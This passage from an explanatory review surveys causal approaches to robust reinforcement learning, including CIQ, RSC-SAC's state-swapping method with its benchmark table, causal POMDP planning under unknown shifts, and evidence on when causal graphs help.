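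The protection carried over only partly to unfamiliar corruption. A version designed for several kinds of corruption scored 195 in Cartpole, enough to count as solving the task, when it was tested on the kind it had trained on. When it had trained only on random noise, it scored 154 under gradient-sign attacks and 96 when either kind could occur. After training on both, it scored 195 in every test.

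CIQ's causal structure describes how its input becomes corrupted, not how the environment works, and the researchers supplied it themselves. CIQ would not detect that its policy relies on a shortcut, such as the position of the opponent's paddle in Pong, because the screen is accurate in that case. The researchers also tested it against only one attack, the gradient-sign attack. An adaptive attacker would also try to fool the corruption detector.

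### Breaking misleading correlations in training

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) addresses shortcuts directly. Its example is a self-driving car that trains in heavy traffic by day and light traffic by night. Neither brightness nor traffic causes the other, but both depend on an unobserved common cause, or confounder, such as the pattern of human activity. The car may learn to base its driving on brightness and then fail when a special event fills the roads at night.

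Conventional robust training prepares for the worst transition function within a fixed distance of the normal one. Ding and colleagues instead let the distribution of the confounder c vary, so that only the combinations of state variables it can produce change. The policy should maximise

min over P in 𝒰 of E[total reward | c drawn from P]

where 𝒰 is the set of permitted distributions. They constructed tasks in which a policy trained this way earns at least T/8 more in the worst case than one from conventional robust training, whatever distance the latter uses. T is the number of steps, each worth at most 1, so in a task of 200 steps the gap is at least 25. The theorem shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

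In practice, nobody knows the confounder. Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates its effect by swapping values between recorded states. It picks one variable i of a state s and replaces its value with that of another state s′, chosen to maximise

(sᵢ − s′ᵢ)² / Σ_{j≠i} (sⱼ − s′ⱼ)²

Suppose a state has brightness 1 and traffic 0.9. Two night-time states have brightness 0, one with traffic 0.2 and the other with traffic 0.8. The first night-time state scores 1/0.49, or about 2, and the second scores 1/0.01, or 100. The algorithm takes the brightness from the second and produces a dark road with traffic of 0.9.

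A learned model then predicts the next state and reward from the altered state. It contains a causal graph, which is a grid of ones and zeros marking which variables affect which. A penalty on the number of links discourages unnecessary ones. The policy trains on a mixture of real and generated steps using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control.

Ding and colleagues built eight tasks with misleading correlations, four in a driving simulator and four with a robot arm. In Door, for example, the positions of the door and its handle are correlated during training. They compared RSC-SAC with ordinary SAC and with ATLA, which trains against a learned attacker on observations. A score of 1 equals SAC's reward under training conditions:

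| Task | SAC, shifted | ATLA, shifted | RSC-SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

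ATLA did worse than SAC on four of the eight tasks, so a policy protected against small perturbations can be more vulnerable to a broken correlation. In Lift, RSC-SAC's protection against broken correlations did not extend to large random noise, which cut its score to 0.44, about the same as SAC's 0.46.

The learned graph seems to matter. Without it, the score fell from 1.02 to 0.51 in Behavior and from 1.04 to 0.87 in Crossing. With the graph but without the swaps, the scores were 0.66 and 0.96. Just penalising large weights in SAC's first layer helped when the misleading variable was irrelevant to the task, but not when both correlated variables mattered, as in Door.

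These tests suit the method well because each state is a short list of meaningful variables, and the shift breaks a correlation between them, as a swap does. Swapping one pixel in a screen image would achieve little. Swapping can also break a real causal link and produce impossible states. Ding and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply when they altered more than 80 per cent of the data.

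### Planning when the shift is unknown

RSC-SAC prepares a policy for shifts in advance. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) instead considers an agent that has a causal model and must work out during use which part of the environment has changed. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state. The agent keeps a probability for every combination of state and possible shift, and updates these probabilities after each observation.

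A hypothetical delivery rover slips on 10 per cent of moves on normal ground and 60 per cent on ice. It starts out treating the two conditions as equally likely. After one slip, the probability of ice is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. Driving fast is worth 10 on normal ground and −5 on ice, while driving slowly is worth 4 on either. If p is the probability of ice, driving fast is worth 10 − 15p on average, so the rover should slow down once p exceeds 0.4.

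On a graph against p, each plan's value is a straight line, and the value of the best plan at any p is given by the highest line. This shape is called piecewise linear and convex. Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that the best plan's value still has this shape when the shift is unknown, for any finite number of steps, so standard planning algorithms that rely on it still apply. However, the agent must track a probability for each combination of state and shift, which means 50,000 probabilities for 1,000 states and 50 possible shifts.

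The agent can't always identify the shift, either. If a fair coin starts to land heads three times in four, the change may have turned half the tails into heads, or it may have turned every tail into heads and half the heads into tails. Both changes give the same results. The paper reports no experiments. The agent must also begin with a correct causal model, which the Atari and robot policies have never had.

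### When causal structure brings no gain

The quality of that model limits other causal methods too. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2026) found in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* that their approach learns an optimal policy for one-step decisions if the causal model is specified well enough. Deng and colleagues also caution that causal inference depends on the quality of its assumptions.

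A correct causal graph may also add nothing. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without a graph on matched data. When the models observed the full state, the graph brought no direct benefit, and both kinds of model had the same error in unfamiliar conditions. The graph did help when the models saw only part of the state, by limiting how errors spread, and when the environment's layout changed. Interventions in the training data helped the models cope with larger numbers of agents. Similarly, in CoinRun, varying the coin's position during training largely prevented the failure without a causal graph.

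The same work found that learning a robust causal representation from correlated, low-level sensor readings was intractable in practice with a limited number of interventions. Most robots start from such readings. Even with the right variables, the benefit of a causal model depends on what changes. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compared models that factor a cause-effect pair in the causal direction with models that factor it in the reverse direction. The causal models adapted much faster when the shift changed the cause.
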